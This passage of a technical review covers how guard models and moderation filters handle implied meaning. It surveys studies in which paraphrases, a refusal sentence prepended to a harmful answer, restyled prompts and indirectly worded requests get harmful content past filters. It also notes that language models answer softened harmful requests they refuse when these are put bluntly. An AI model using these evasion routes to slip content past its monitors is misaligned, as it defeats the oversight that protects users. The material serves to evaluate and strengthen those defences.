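| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 52% | 57% | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 51% | 63% | 63% | 35% | 45% |
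| Native speakers | – | – | – | – | 85% | 79% |

It is no longer plausible that language models in general cannot understand hints. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than the ten native speakers on the sitcom questions, and its score on the yes-or-no exchanges matches the human average that Ruis and colleagues reported. Cao and colleagues tested it with its built-in reasoning off or at a minimum, and they did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so the best current scores are probably higher.

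The other models vary widely. Llama-3.3-70B is nearly perfect on indirect requests but misses more than half of the irony in the sitcom. Unusually, size hardly seems to matter on the yes-or-no exchanges. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) scored 75%, well above DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average on these exchanges by about 4.5 points.

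The models' errors usually came from taking the words literally. Literal readings made up 79% of their errors on the written English scenes. On the sitcom dialogues, literal readings were a larger share of the models' errors than of the native speakers'. A filter with this tendency would read the pension remark as a plain statement about somebody's mother and let it through.

Accuracy can also depend on the language. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 67% across all the English tasks and 54% across the Chinese ones, while Gemini scored about 93% in both. *MultiPragEval* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested older models on 300 questions each in English, German, Korean and Chinese, and found large gaps between languages. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the 15 models, ranged from 77% in Chinese to 87% in Korean. Llama-2-7B scored 22% in English and 3–4% in the other languages. Guessing among the five options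 would score about 20%, but the model strongly favoured the literal option, which was wrong. An operator who tests a filter for hints only in English therefore learns little about how it handles them in other languages.

### Memory, easy options and changed contexts

Models may score well on old questions partly because the questions were in their training data. Cao and colleagues took their written English scenes from a collection that *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) had also used and linked to online, so a model from 2026 may have been trained on them.

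The sitcom questions reduce this risk, because Cao and colleagues shortened the scenes, replaced the characters' names and wrote most of the answer options themselves. Across humour, irony and flouted maxims, Gemini's average fell from 99% on the written English scenes to 87% on the sitcom. Memory is only one possible reason for the fall, because the sitcom questions are also hard for people, with native speakers averaging 77%. Some of the risk also remains, since the dialogue keeps the wording of the scripts and the correct answer to each humour question is the original punchline.

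Obviously wrong options can also inflate a score. *Beyond Understanding* (2025), which tests idioms and proverbs, notes that a model can often eliminate an absurd explanation without knowing what the phrase means. Some of its wrong explanations therefore differ from the right one in a single element, such as who does what to whom.

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) dealt with both problems by keeping a question fixed and changing the situation around it. For example, "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a father asks his daughter while she is playing a video game, but when a panicked student asks her classmates, it implies that she has not done her own. The wrong options are mostly readings that would be right in another situation, so a model that has only learned what the question usually means will fail.

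On 400 hard cases, people averaged 88%. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65%, GPT-5 at 62% and the small GPT-5-nano at 45%. The paper's introduction instead lists GPT-4o as the best model, at 76%. Arai and Ren chose the hard cases partly because annotators and models disagreed on them, so the gap between people and models looks larger than it would on a random sample. On the full set of 819 cases, GPT-4o scored about 82%.

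The errors in this test were the opposite of those in *PILAPS*. Models often read too much into a remark, especially by seeing hostility in it. In one case, an older sibling asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, whether they need help. People took this as a kind offer, but a model took it as a claim that the younger sibling couldn't cope. In other cases, a model based its whole interpretation on one detail, such as a "sheepish" expression.

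A filter can miss violations by reading text too literally or raise false alarms by reading too much into it, and instructions that correct one error may make the other worse. Arai and Ren found that asking for a charitable reading was useful for small models, but such a prompt could lead a filter to excuse a real hint at a violation.

### Filtering without a cue

Every question in these tests signals that there is something to interpret. In the yes-or-no exchanges, each reply means either yes or no, so a model never has to consider that it means neither. Most chatbot answers imply nothing forbidden, so a filter has to decide whether there is a hint at all. *MultiPragEval* comes closer to this situation than the other tests, because some of its questions have only a literal meaning and some have no correct option.

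Accuracy on a forced choice is also a poor guide to recall at a low false-positive rate. A filter that correctly classified 86% of implied recommendations and 86% of harmless answers would block 14 of every hundred harmless answers, far more than most operators would accept. None of these tests measures how many implied recommendations the filter would still catch if its threshold were raised to block fewer harmless answers.

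Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, measured how much an LLM judge's performance depends on being told what to look for. They had language models write answers with or without one of ten kinds of manipulation, such as undisclosed product promotion or false claims of expertise. The judges were given each answer together with its prompt. Some were told which kind of manipulation to look for, some were given definitions of all ten, and some were told only to look for manipulation in general.

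| What the judge knew | GPT-5.4: missed | GPT-5.4: false alarms | o3: missed | o3: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact kind | 18% | 11% | 22% | 10% |
| All ten definitions | 18% | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| A general instruction | 27% | 10% | 52% | 3% |

o3's decline partly reflects greater caution about flagging, since its false positives also fell. GPT-5.4 gives a cleaner comparison because its false-positive rate barely changed. It missed 50% more violations when given a general instruction instead of the exact definition. The manipulation in this experiment was overt, so the figures measure how much a cue helps rather than how well the judges understood hints.

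A bank's filter for investment advice is like the judge told what to look for. A general chatbot's filter with a long policy is more like the judge given ten definitions. The judge given a general instruction is like a filter facing a harm that the policy's writers did not foresee.

The tests also give models more context than many filters receive. Yue and colleagues added notes on the characters' relationships and backgrounds where a reader would need them, and removed dialogues that depended on slang or internet jokes, which excludes most coded language. Arai and Ren dropped about a fifth of their cases because fewer than four of five annotators agreed on the meaning. Ruis and colleagues deliberately kept ambiguous exchanges, which is one reason their human annotators did not score higher. A filter has to classify disputed cases too, and its policy may not settle them.

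### Speakers who want to be able to deny it

Grice's account assumes that the speaker wants the hearer to understand. In an insinuation, the speaker wants one listener to understand but also wants to be able to deny the message. Camp writes in *Just saying, just kidding* that the speaker usually says something with a harmless stated meaning to convey a risky unstated one. Henry II is said to have asked whether no one would rid him of a meddlesome priest. After his knights killed the Archbishop of Canterbury, he denied having meant that they should. Camp's puzzle is that such a denial can work even when everyone involved knows it is false.

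Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, explain why people speak indirectly, using the example of a driver who is considering bribing a police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is honest. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the fine is €200, the bribe €50 and the cost of an arrest €5,000, and that half of all officers are corrupt. Staying silent costs the driver €200. An open offer costs €50 half the time and €5,000 the other half, or €2,525 on average. A veiled offer costs €125 on average, provided that corrupt officers understand it and honest ones can't prove anything and write the ticket. Even if only one officer in a hundred were corrupt, a veiled offer would cost €198.50 on average, slightly less than silence.

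A filter checking a veiled message is in the position of an honest officer offered a veiled bribe, but it does not need enough evidence for a charge, because blocking an answer is a much less serious step than arresting a driver. Once the filter has blocked the text, the sender gains nothing by denying the hint. The harmless reading still protects the message when many innocent answers look similar, because the filter can then catch the hint only by blocking many of them too.

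Philosophers disagree about why denials work. In April 2026, MIT News reported the philosopher Berstler's view that deniability is a by-product of other social practices, such as open secrecy, in which people avoid acknowledging what they all know. If she is right, insinuations are protected partly by a social convention that need not apply to a filter. But people who label training data may still follow that convention and mark a deniable remark as harmless because they can't point to anything explicitly harmful in it.

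*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) summarises Camp's earlier distinction between what speakers mutually believe and the conversational record, which contains only what they are officially committed to. An LLM judge that has to find a recommendation in the text may search only the record and find none in the pension remark. Asking the judge what the user would reasonably conclude directs it to the shared beliefs instead. Camp argues that in law and in ordinary conversation, a speaker's liability depends on how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to take the words, whatever the speaker later claims to have meant.

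Cao and colleagues tried a related instruction that asked models to reason about the speaker's thoughts and intentions before answering. On the English tasks, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 81% to 85% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 67% to 71%, but lowered Gemini's from 93% to 92%. The mix of errors shifted from literal readings toward other wrong readings.

Neither *PILAPS* nor *DRInQ* has a separate category for insinuation. The closest is the *PILAPS* category for deceit, which tests whether a model recognises that a speaker is trying to mislead someone. Gemini answered all of these questions correctly in English, and the four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer scored between 65% and 78%. But an insinuating speaker, unlike a deceiver, reveals the aim to one listener while hiding it from another. The high scores on indirect requests are even weaker evidence that models can detect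 insinuation. Lee and Pinker distinguish veiled bribes from requests such as "Can you pass the salt?", which are so conventional that hearers rarely notice the literal meaning.

### The size of guard models

The best scores come from large models, but operators often want a small, fast filter. WildGuard has about 7 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 has versions with 8 billion and 1 billion. In *PILAPS*, the four general models with 3 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 57% and 66% on the written English scenes and between 40% and 50% on the dialogue tasks.

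Better prompts help small models, though unevenly. Arai and Ren raised GPT-5-nano from 41% to 73% on their full set with a prompt that set out the steps of a listener's reasoning. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) tested prompts based on Grice's theory. Two models with 7 to 14 billion parameters improved on irony, one from 47% to 70% and the other from 40% to 55%, but both got slightly worse on flouted maxims. A guard model that returns a score without written reasoning cannot benefit from such prompts in the same way.

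None of these studies tested a guard model, so they are only indirect evidence of how well such models perform. A small guard model trained on labelled violations might detect hinted violations of its own policy better than a general model of the same size, if its training examples include hints.

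## Experiments that reword a text and keep its meaning

To test whether a guard model's verdicts depend on meaning or wording, researchers reword a text without changing its meaning and compare the verdicts. A filter that relies on meaning should give "Buy X" and "X is where your savings should go" the same verdict. Most of these experiments test guard models on answers, but an important one on keywords used only prompts.

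### Filters that match exact text

Exact matching is the limiting case because it ignores meaning. Companies use it to block short lists of words and to stop a model from copying long passages of its training data, which may be private or copyrighted. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option in its programming assistant, Copilot, that blocks suggestions of 150 or more characters if they match public code, ignoring differences in spacing.

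Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, found that small changes could defeat Copilot's matching filter. With the filter on, Copilot would not complete a famous function from its usual opening lines. When the researchers changed the style of the prompt, Copilot reproduced the whole function in the new style, and the filter found no match. Sometimes this happened without any deliberate change to the prompt. Given ordinary text from its training data, Copilot made small errors in spelling, capitalization or spacing, and the filter let the near-copy through.

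GitHub had not published how its filter worked, so Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter one, called MemFree. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether it would complete a ten-token run on its list, and if so makes the model choose another. The list is stored in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a listed run but occasionally flags an unlisted one. Listing only runs that occur repeatedly let the researchers cover an 800-gigabyte training collection with a 1.6-gigabyte filter.

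MemFree blocks every listed run, but a policy against copying covers much more than listed runs. In a 50-token passage, changing every tenth token breaks all 41 runs of ten, because each run contains one of the changed tokens, and leaves 90% of the passage as it was. Ippolito and colleagues found outputs of this kind, many of them lists of numbers, in which MemFree had changed only occasional tokens.

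They also measured how much memorised text exact matching misses when no filter is running. They counted a continuation as a near-copy if its BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.75. Including near-copies raised the measured amount of memorised text by up to a factor of two. They warn that this cut-off may include some texts that a person would not call copies and exclude others that a person would.

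In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap in more detail. They gave a model 50 tokens of a text and estimated the probability that it would produce the next 50 with at most five edits, counting the passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%. The smallest Llama 2 model had 240 extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby*, and the largest had 4,324. About a third of each total (76 and 1,606) would not have qualified if only exact copies had counted. Many of the edits were as slight as a space next to a dash. The researchers measured what models can produce and did not run a filter on the output.

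The legal paper *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that a near-verbatim copy can infringe copyright, so an operator who wants to prevent infringement needs to detect more than exact copies.

Better matching can narrow the gap. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes a filter that looks for runs of only 25 characters and joins overlapping matches into longer quotes. It is guaranteed to find every quotation of at least 25 characters from its collection, including passages stitched together from several short quotes. But a thorough paraphrase may not share even one such run with the original. Copilot still relies on matching, and compares about 150 characters of code with an index of public repositories. GitHub reports that it typically finds matches in less than 1% of suggestions, but this figure excludes copies that the matching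 misses.

### Paraphrase sets for six guard models

A guard model could in principle do much better, since it learns from examples and does not need a matching string. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this on answers, using a large and a small version of each of three guard models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma.

Their procedure had four steps:

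1. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small general language model, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a collection built around implied hate.
2. The same model rephrased each answer several times, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone.
3. The same model then judged whether each new version meant the same as the original, and Pinneri and Louizos discarded those it rejected.
4. Each guard model scored the original and the remaining paraphrases.

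The score is the guard's estimate of the probability that an answer is safe, and a score below 0.5 counts as a violation. The label flip rate is the share of original answers with at least one paraphrase on the other side of that threshold. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for originals that the guard scored as confidently unsafe (0.25 or less), confidently safe (0.75 or more) or in between.

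| Guard model | Flips, confidently unsafe | Flips, in between | Flips, confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips are expected in the middle column, where a small change in score can move an answer across the threshold. Flips in the confidently unsafe column are more worrying because, taken at face value, they mean that a guard will often pass a paraphrase of an answer it blocks with high confidence.

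### What the flip rates measure

These rates overstate how often a single rewording gets through, because one misjudged paraphrase makes the whole set count as a flip. If each answer had ten paraphrases and the guard misjudged each one independently 7% of the time, the chance of at least one flip would be 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%. A filter that checks one answer from a model would have an error rate closer to 7%, but a user who asked for ten versions would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one past it. People who choose their wording deliberately can do better than chance. Bassani and Sanchez (2025) found in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* that simple changes to the input could evade most of the 15 guard models they tested.

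The confidently unsafe group also seems to be small. Pinneri and Louizos do not give its size, but 35.71% is 5 out of 14, 53.12% is 17 out of 32, and the other four rates match fractions with denominators under 20. Larger groups could produce the same percentages, but it would be odd if all six did. If Granite Guardian 2B flipped on 5 of 14 answers, its true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 65%, so the ranking of the six guards is unreliable. The safe group must be much bigger, since a rate of 0.06% is impossible with fewer than about 1,500 answers.

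This imbalance matters because the experiment groups answers by the guard's own score, not by whether they break a rule. If a guard mistakenly gives a harmless answer an unusually low score, paraphrases of that answer will probably score higher, and the experiment will record a flip when the guard has corrected a false alarm. With so many safe answers in the test, such mistakes could make up a good part of the unsafe group. Without human labels, nobody can tell how many flips are corrected false alarms and how many are violations that would get through.

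Pinneri and Louizos also report an average flip rate for each guard that weights the three groups equally. For Llama Guard 3 8B, it is 44.5%. If the test had 20 confidently unsafe answers, 30 in between and 1,950 confidently safe (invented but not unreasonable numbers), the guard would flip on only about 2% of all answers.

The paraphrases may also be unreliable, because the same small model wrote and checked them. Pinneri and Louizos tested the model as a checker on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the standard for near-identical meaning. They report a figure of over 90% when they keep only the model's most confident judgments, but this finds fewer than 7% of the genuine paraphrases.

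The 64% figure is probably too low for this experiment. Three quarters of the rated pairs were not paraphrases, whereas a model told to rephrase a sentence usually produces one. On the rated pairs, the checker accepted 57% of the true paraphrases and 10% of the others. If 80% of Qwen's attempts were good and the checker accepted good and bad attempts at those same rates, about 96% of the accepted ones would be good. But a failed paraphrase is likely to be close in meaning to the original, which makes it harder to reject than an unrelated sentence.

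Some published paraphrases don't quite keep the original meaning. One replaces an order to let nobody in with advice to prevent unauthorised access, which still allows authorised visitors, and Llama Guard's safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. Another restates a proposal to exclude people with mental disabilities from society but adds that this is for their own protection, and the score rises from 0.26 to 0.87. The added excuse makes this paraphrase inexact, but the proposal is the same, so Llama Guard does seem to have missed a violation.

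The instability also appears in two sets of responses that people wrote and checked, one of refusals and one of expressions of agreement, so bad paraphrases cannot fully explain it. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every refusal in the set an average safety score of at least 0.96, but for a few prompts, a reworded refusal scored up to 0.99 lower or higher than the original. Such swings must be uncommon, given the high averages. Because a refusal breaks no rule, these swings in refusal scores would cause false alarms, not missed violations.

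### Training a guard model to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then used the paraphrase sets for training. For each set, they calculated one target score and adjusted the guard to reduce the average distance between that target and the score of each paraphrase:

loss = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − target|,

where pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i and n is the number of paraphrases.

The choice of target matters because a few high scores can pull the mean upward. Suppose a guard gives five versions of an investment recommendation safety scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The mean is 0.55, so training toward it would teach the guard to pass all five. Pinneri and Louizos instead convert the scores to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and check whether they are skewed. If a few scores are much higher than the rest, as here, the target is the 25th percentile, 0.30, and the guard learns to block all five. If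 the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

If a few scores are much lower than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile. With scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the target would be 0.70, and the guard would learn to pass all five versions even if its two low scores were right. The calculation uses no human labels, so the method makes the guard's verdicts consistent with one another but not necessarily with the policy. A guard that recognised only two of ten versions of the pension remark might stop recognising even those two.

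On the main measure, training cut the average flip rate across the six guards by 58%, from 36% to 15%. Part of this drop may come from answers moving between groups. Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that divides the log-odds of every score by a constant, shows how large that effect can be. It can pull scores toward 0.5 but never across it, so every text keeps its verdict. Yet it cut ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate from 38.9% to zero in the confidently unsafe group and from 50% to 3% in the middle group, only because different answers now fell into each group.

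Dividing the answers only at 0.5 removes this effect, and Pinneri and Louizos give those figures in an appendix. Among answers that a guard at first judged unsafe, training reduced the mean flip rate by a third, from 68% to 45%. Among answers first judged safe, the rate rose slightly, from 1.6% to 2.6%, with increases for five of the six guards. The improvement on flagged answers is therefore smaller than the headline figure.

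It also improved accuracy slightly, by an average of 1.6 percentage points on BeaverTails, a collection of answers that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. The two simpler targets, the mean and the median, slightly lowered accuracy. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Both ShieldGemma models were right on less than half of BeaverTails before and after training.

A further test used paraphrases in styles that the training had not included: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. After training, all six guards flipped less often on confidently unsafe answers, and the rate for Llama Guard 3 1B fell from 85% to 27%. On confidently safe answers, the guards' flip rates before training were 6% to 49%, compared with under 1% for ordinary paraphrases. Training lowered these rates for three guards and raised them for the other three, including Granite Guardian 8B,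 which went from 19% to 27%. Because the effect depends on the guard, an operator who adopted this training would have to check false alarms on unusual styles separately.

### Keywords in prompts

Why would a model with billions of parameters react to wording at all? Its training data is one likely reason. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words that tend to appear with one label in the data used to train WildGuard. They scored each word w and label y by

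LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y)).

The logarithm is large when the word makes the label much more likely than usual, and the factor in front of it gives more weight to common words. Question marks and question words were among the strongest signs of a safe prompt, because the synthetic safe prompts were mostly questions and the harmful ones mostly commands. A guard model can score well on such data by learning to tell questions from commands.

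To test whether guards had learned this, Tasawong and colleagues made meaningless lists of words typical of harmful prompts. The lists contained no request, so a guard should allow them. WildGuard and NemoGuard, a guard model from Nvidia, generally rejected these lists more often than lists of random words, and rejected more of them as the lists grew longer.

The reverse experiment bears more directly on missed violations. The researchers added words typical of safe prompts to 683 otherwise unchanged harmful prompts. NemoGuard missed up to 135 of them, or 20%, compared with about 40 without the added words, as estimated from its recall on the unaltered prompts. WildGuard missed at most 20, or 3%, so guards can differ a lot in how much they rely on keywords.

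Results on six public benchmarks are consistent with this. WildGuard's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 98% on XSTest, whose safe prompts contain about as many safe-sounding words as WildGuard's training data. Its precision was 40% on ORBench, whose safe prompts contain half as many. The comparison is only suggestive, because precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains and how difficult its safe prompts are.

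Tasawong and colleagues then tried to subtract the effect of keywords. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and subtracted a share of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. Removing the full effect of harmful-sounding words raised WildGuard's average precision from 69% to 75% but lowered its recall from 94% to 86%. Removing the effect of safe-sounding words instead raised recall to 95% and lowered precision to 65%. Some of WildGuard's correct verdicts had evidently depended on the keywords.

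They tested only prompts and say the effect on answers needs further study. An answer filter trained on the same kind of data could well learn similar patterns, and the pension remark contains no word typical of a forbidden recommendation.

### Refusals inside harmful answers

For answers, there is direct evidence of a related shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two widely used training collections. In WildGuardMix, which WildGuard's developers used, 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of those refusals are labelled harmless. In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. This pattern arises because developers often get the harmless answers from models trained to refuse and the harmful ones from models without that training.

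Nothing in such data teaches a guard to distinguish an answer that refuses from one that merely contains a refusal. Feng and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding a short refusal sentence to harmful answers and leaving the rest unchanged. They used three refusal sentences and, as a control, three neutral sentences of similar length. An answer counted as lost if the guard flagged the original but passed it with at least one of the three sentences at the start. The table gives results for 282 harmful answers from WildGuard's test set.

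| Guard model | Training data | Flagged as written | Lost with a refusal | Lost with a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
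| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard's loss of 37.7% is a share of all 282 answers. It had originally flagged 67.4% of them, so it lost more than half of what it had caught. One of the three sentences was enough to cause the whole loss. The neutral sentences had almost no effect on WildGuard, so the refusal caused the loss rather than the extra text.

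The two guards at the bottom of the table lost about 5%, hardly more than they lost with a neutral sentence. Their training data comes from Aegis2, which includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers that explain a danger, offer other help or change the subject as well as refusing. This suggests that varied safe examples protect a guard, but the guards also differ in their underlying models and other training. A firmer test would train the same model separately on each kind of data.

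When Feng and colleagues built up a refusal piece by piece, WildGuard's losses rose from under 5% for a fragment to 21% for a complete sentence, while a fragment with no refusal in it had no effect, so single keywords do not explain the losses. WildGuard apparently recognises what a refusal means and gives that meaning too much weight. This is a different failure from missing a paraphrase, and better recognition of paraphrases would not fix it. It might even make the mistake more common, because the guard would recognise refusals in more wordings.

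The refusal's position made less difference than one might expect. A refusal at the end of the answer made WildGuard miss 20% of the harmful answers on its own test set and 59% on the Aegis2 test set. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family, by 6 to 7 percentage points on average, which is a drawback of the small, fast models that operators prefer. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) ran a similar test on LLM judges, adding an apology to an otherwise unchanged answer, and found that judges are not robust to such additions either.

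Feng and colleagues also tried to repair seven of the guards without retraining them. For each guard, they collected up to 300 cases where a refusal had changed a correct verdict, and 150 ordinary answers whose verdicts should stay the same. They then searched for internal components (attention heads and individual neurons) that produced the error but were not needed for the correct verdicts, and permanently switched them off. These made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components.

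Mean losses on WildGuard's test set fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The search had used only refusals at the start of an answer, but losses from refusals in the middle or at the end also fell. Losses fell on BeaverTails too, which the search had not used. The two GuardReasoner models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, improved least, and the smaller one still lost 11.7%.

The repair also made most of the guards more likely to flag any answer. WildGuard's recall on unaltered answers rose from 67% to 72%, but its published scores imply that its precision fell from about 87% to 81%, so more of its flags were false alarms. Switching off only neurons, not attention heads, eliminated WildGuard's losses from refusals at the start of answers but reduced its recall to 30%. The method requires access to the guard's internal components, which an operator who rents a moderation service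 doesn't have. It also can only remove a shortcut that someone has already found.

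## Experiments that state the same aim less plainly

Karne measured how guard models react when users state the same aim more or less explicitly. This differs from paraphrasing, because a paraphrase can be as blunt as the original. The guards in this experiment read users' requests, not the model's answers. The results still matter for output filters, because many guard models check both and are trained for both on the same kind of data.

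### One request at three levels

Karne started with 714 harmful requests from three public test collections and ended with 647, each in three versions. The indirect version leaves the reader to infer the aim, the direct version states it in neutral words, and the blunt version states it outright. One of the three versions was the collection's own wording, which was blunt for 335 requests, direct for 298 and indirect for only 14. These collections therefore barely test whether a filter can detect an implied aim.

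Claude Opus 5, a language model, wrote the missing versions. Two language models then judged whether the versions made the same request in the same detail, and rated each version's explicitness from 1 to 10. Karne kept a set only if both judges agreed that the request had not changed and the average rating rose by at least two points at each step. The final ratings averaged 3.3, 6.2 and 9.1.

One of the judges was the model that had done the rewriting, so the human check is stronger evidence. Two annotators read 100 sets in shuffled order and found that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of them. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33%, against 17% for guessing, mostly because they ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The evidence is therefore strong that the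 indirect version is less explicit than the other two, but weak that the direct and blunt versions differ as intended.

The versions also differ in more than explicitness. Indirect versions are the longest, with a median of 46 tokens, compared with 32 for blunt and 20 for direct. A blunt version may also declare the speaker's malice, which is evidence of intent that the indirect version lacks. A guard that flags blunt versions more often may be responding partly to that evidence and not just to tone.

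Of the 67 requests that dropped out, 29 did so because Claude refused to rewrite them. Most of those 29 were about biology, so the results provide little evidence about one of the areas that worry operators most.

### What the guards flagged

Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and kept that threshold at every level.

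| Guard | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | AUROC, indirect | AUROC, blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Every guard flagged more requests as the wording got plainer. For the three trained guards, most of the rise came between the indirect and direct versions, a difference the annotators could also reliably see. As the wording became less direct, AUROC fell much less than the flag rates. Qwen3Guard still ranked a random indirect request above a random harmless prompt 85% of the time, but most indirect requests scored below a threshold strict enough for real traffic.

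The detection rate of gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict, varied least with how plainly requests were worded. It caught more of the indirect requests than any other model tested, and fewer of the blunt ones. Its scores are so close to 1 that random variation determines some verdicts, and between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from run to run. Karne therefore used the majority verdict from three runs.

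### Requests that the model would answer

Blocking a request achieves little if the model would have refused it anyway. Karne therefore sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a version as answered if at least one reply gave the requested help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

There were 344 requests that Gemma refused in their blunt form and answered in a softer one. Llama Guard 3 let 321 of these through, Qwen3Guard 245, WildGuard 177 and gpt-oss-safeguard 153. At the indirect level, each guard had lower recall on the requests that Gemma answered than on those it refused:

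| Guard | Recall, refused | Recall, answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

The answered requests may have been milder, in which case it was correct for the guards to flag fewer of them. Karne checked this by splitting the requests into eight categories of harm. With the four guards pooled, recall was higher on refused requests in every category, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Severity could still differ within a category.

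The content of the answers is better evidence. For 297 of the 344 requests, two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Human annotators were stricter and judged nearly all the answers they read to be harmful. The graders compared each answer with the original request, not with the softened version that produced it. This keeps soft wording from making a harmful answer look acceptable, but it gives the graders information a deployed filter would not have.

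The pattern also appeared with a second model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. This model refused 470 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. The best guard missed 195 of those 470.

Lowering the threshold catches many of the missed requests but also flags more harmless prompts. WildGuard missed 177 of Gemma's 344 requests at a 1% false-positive rate, 80 at 5% and 39 at 10%. The choice of harmless prompts used to set the threshold matters almost as much. When Karne set the 1% threshold on a different collection of real conversations, whose harmless prompts tended to score higher, WildGuard's misses rose to 258 and Qwen3Guard's to 330. The recall figures therefore depend on the traffic an operator expects, although the gap between refused and answered requests remained in both collections.

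### Activation probes and combined monitors

A probe can use information the protected model has computed about a request, which might help it do better than a guard that reads only text. Karne tested two trained probes and Latent Guard, which compares the model's internal state on a request with its average state on known harmful and harmless requests. They flagged between 43% and 45% of the indirect requests. Their recall was only 21% to 24% on the indirect requests that Gemma answered, compared with 66% to 71% on those it refused.

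Gemma's internal state helps explain this. Karne measured how strongly the model represented each request as harmful, in units of the standard deviation among harmless prompts. Refused requests averaged 3.1 in their indirect form and 4.9 in their blunt form, while answered requests stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 at every level. Latent Guard's threshold on this scale was 2.1. Gemma tended to answer the requests it represented as less harmful, and a probe that uses the same representation will tend to let them through.

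Combining monitors helped less than it would have if their misses were unrelated. WildGuard missed 177 of the 344 requests and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153. If those misses were unrelated, about 79 requests (177 × 153 / 344) would have got past both, but 108 did. The pair also had a higher false-positive rate, 1.8%, because it combined the false alarms of both guards. At that same rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so adding WildGuard caught only eight more requests.

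Karne tested pairs of monitors that flagged a request if either monitor flagged it. At a combined false-positive rate of 1%, none of these pairs beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' rankings helped one pair out of 21, reducing misses to 133. Using all seven monitors together increased misses to 184, because each needed a much stricter threshold.

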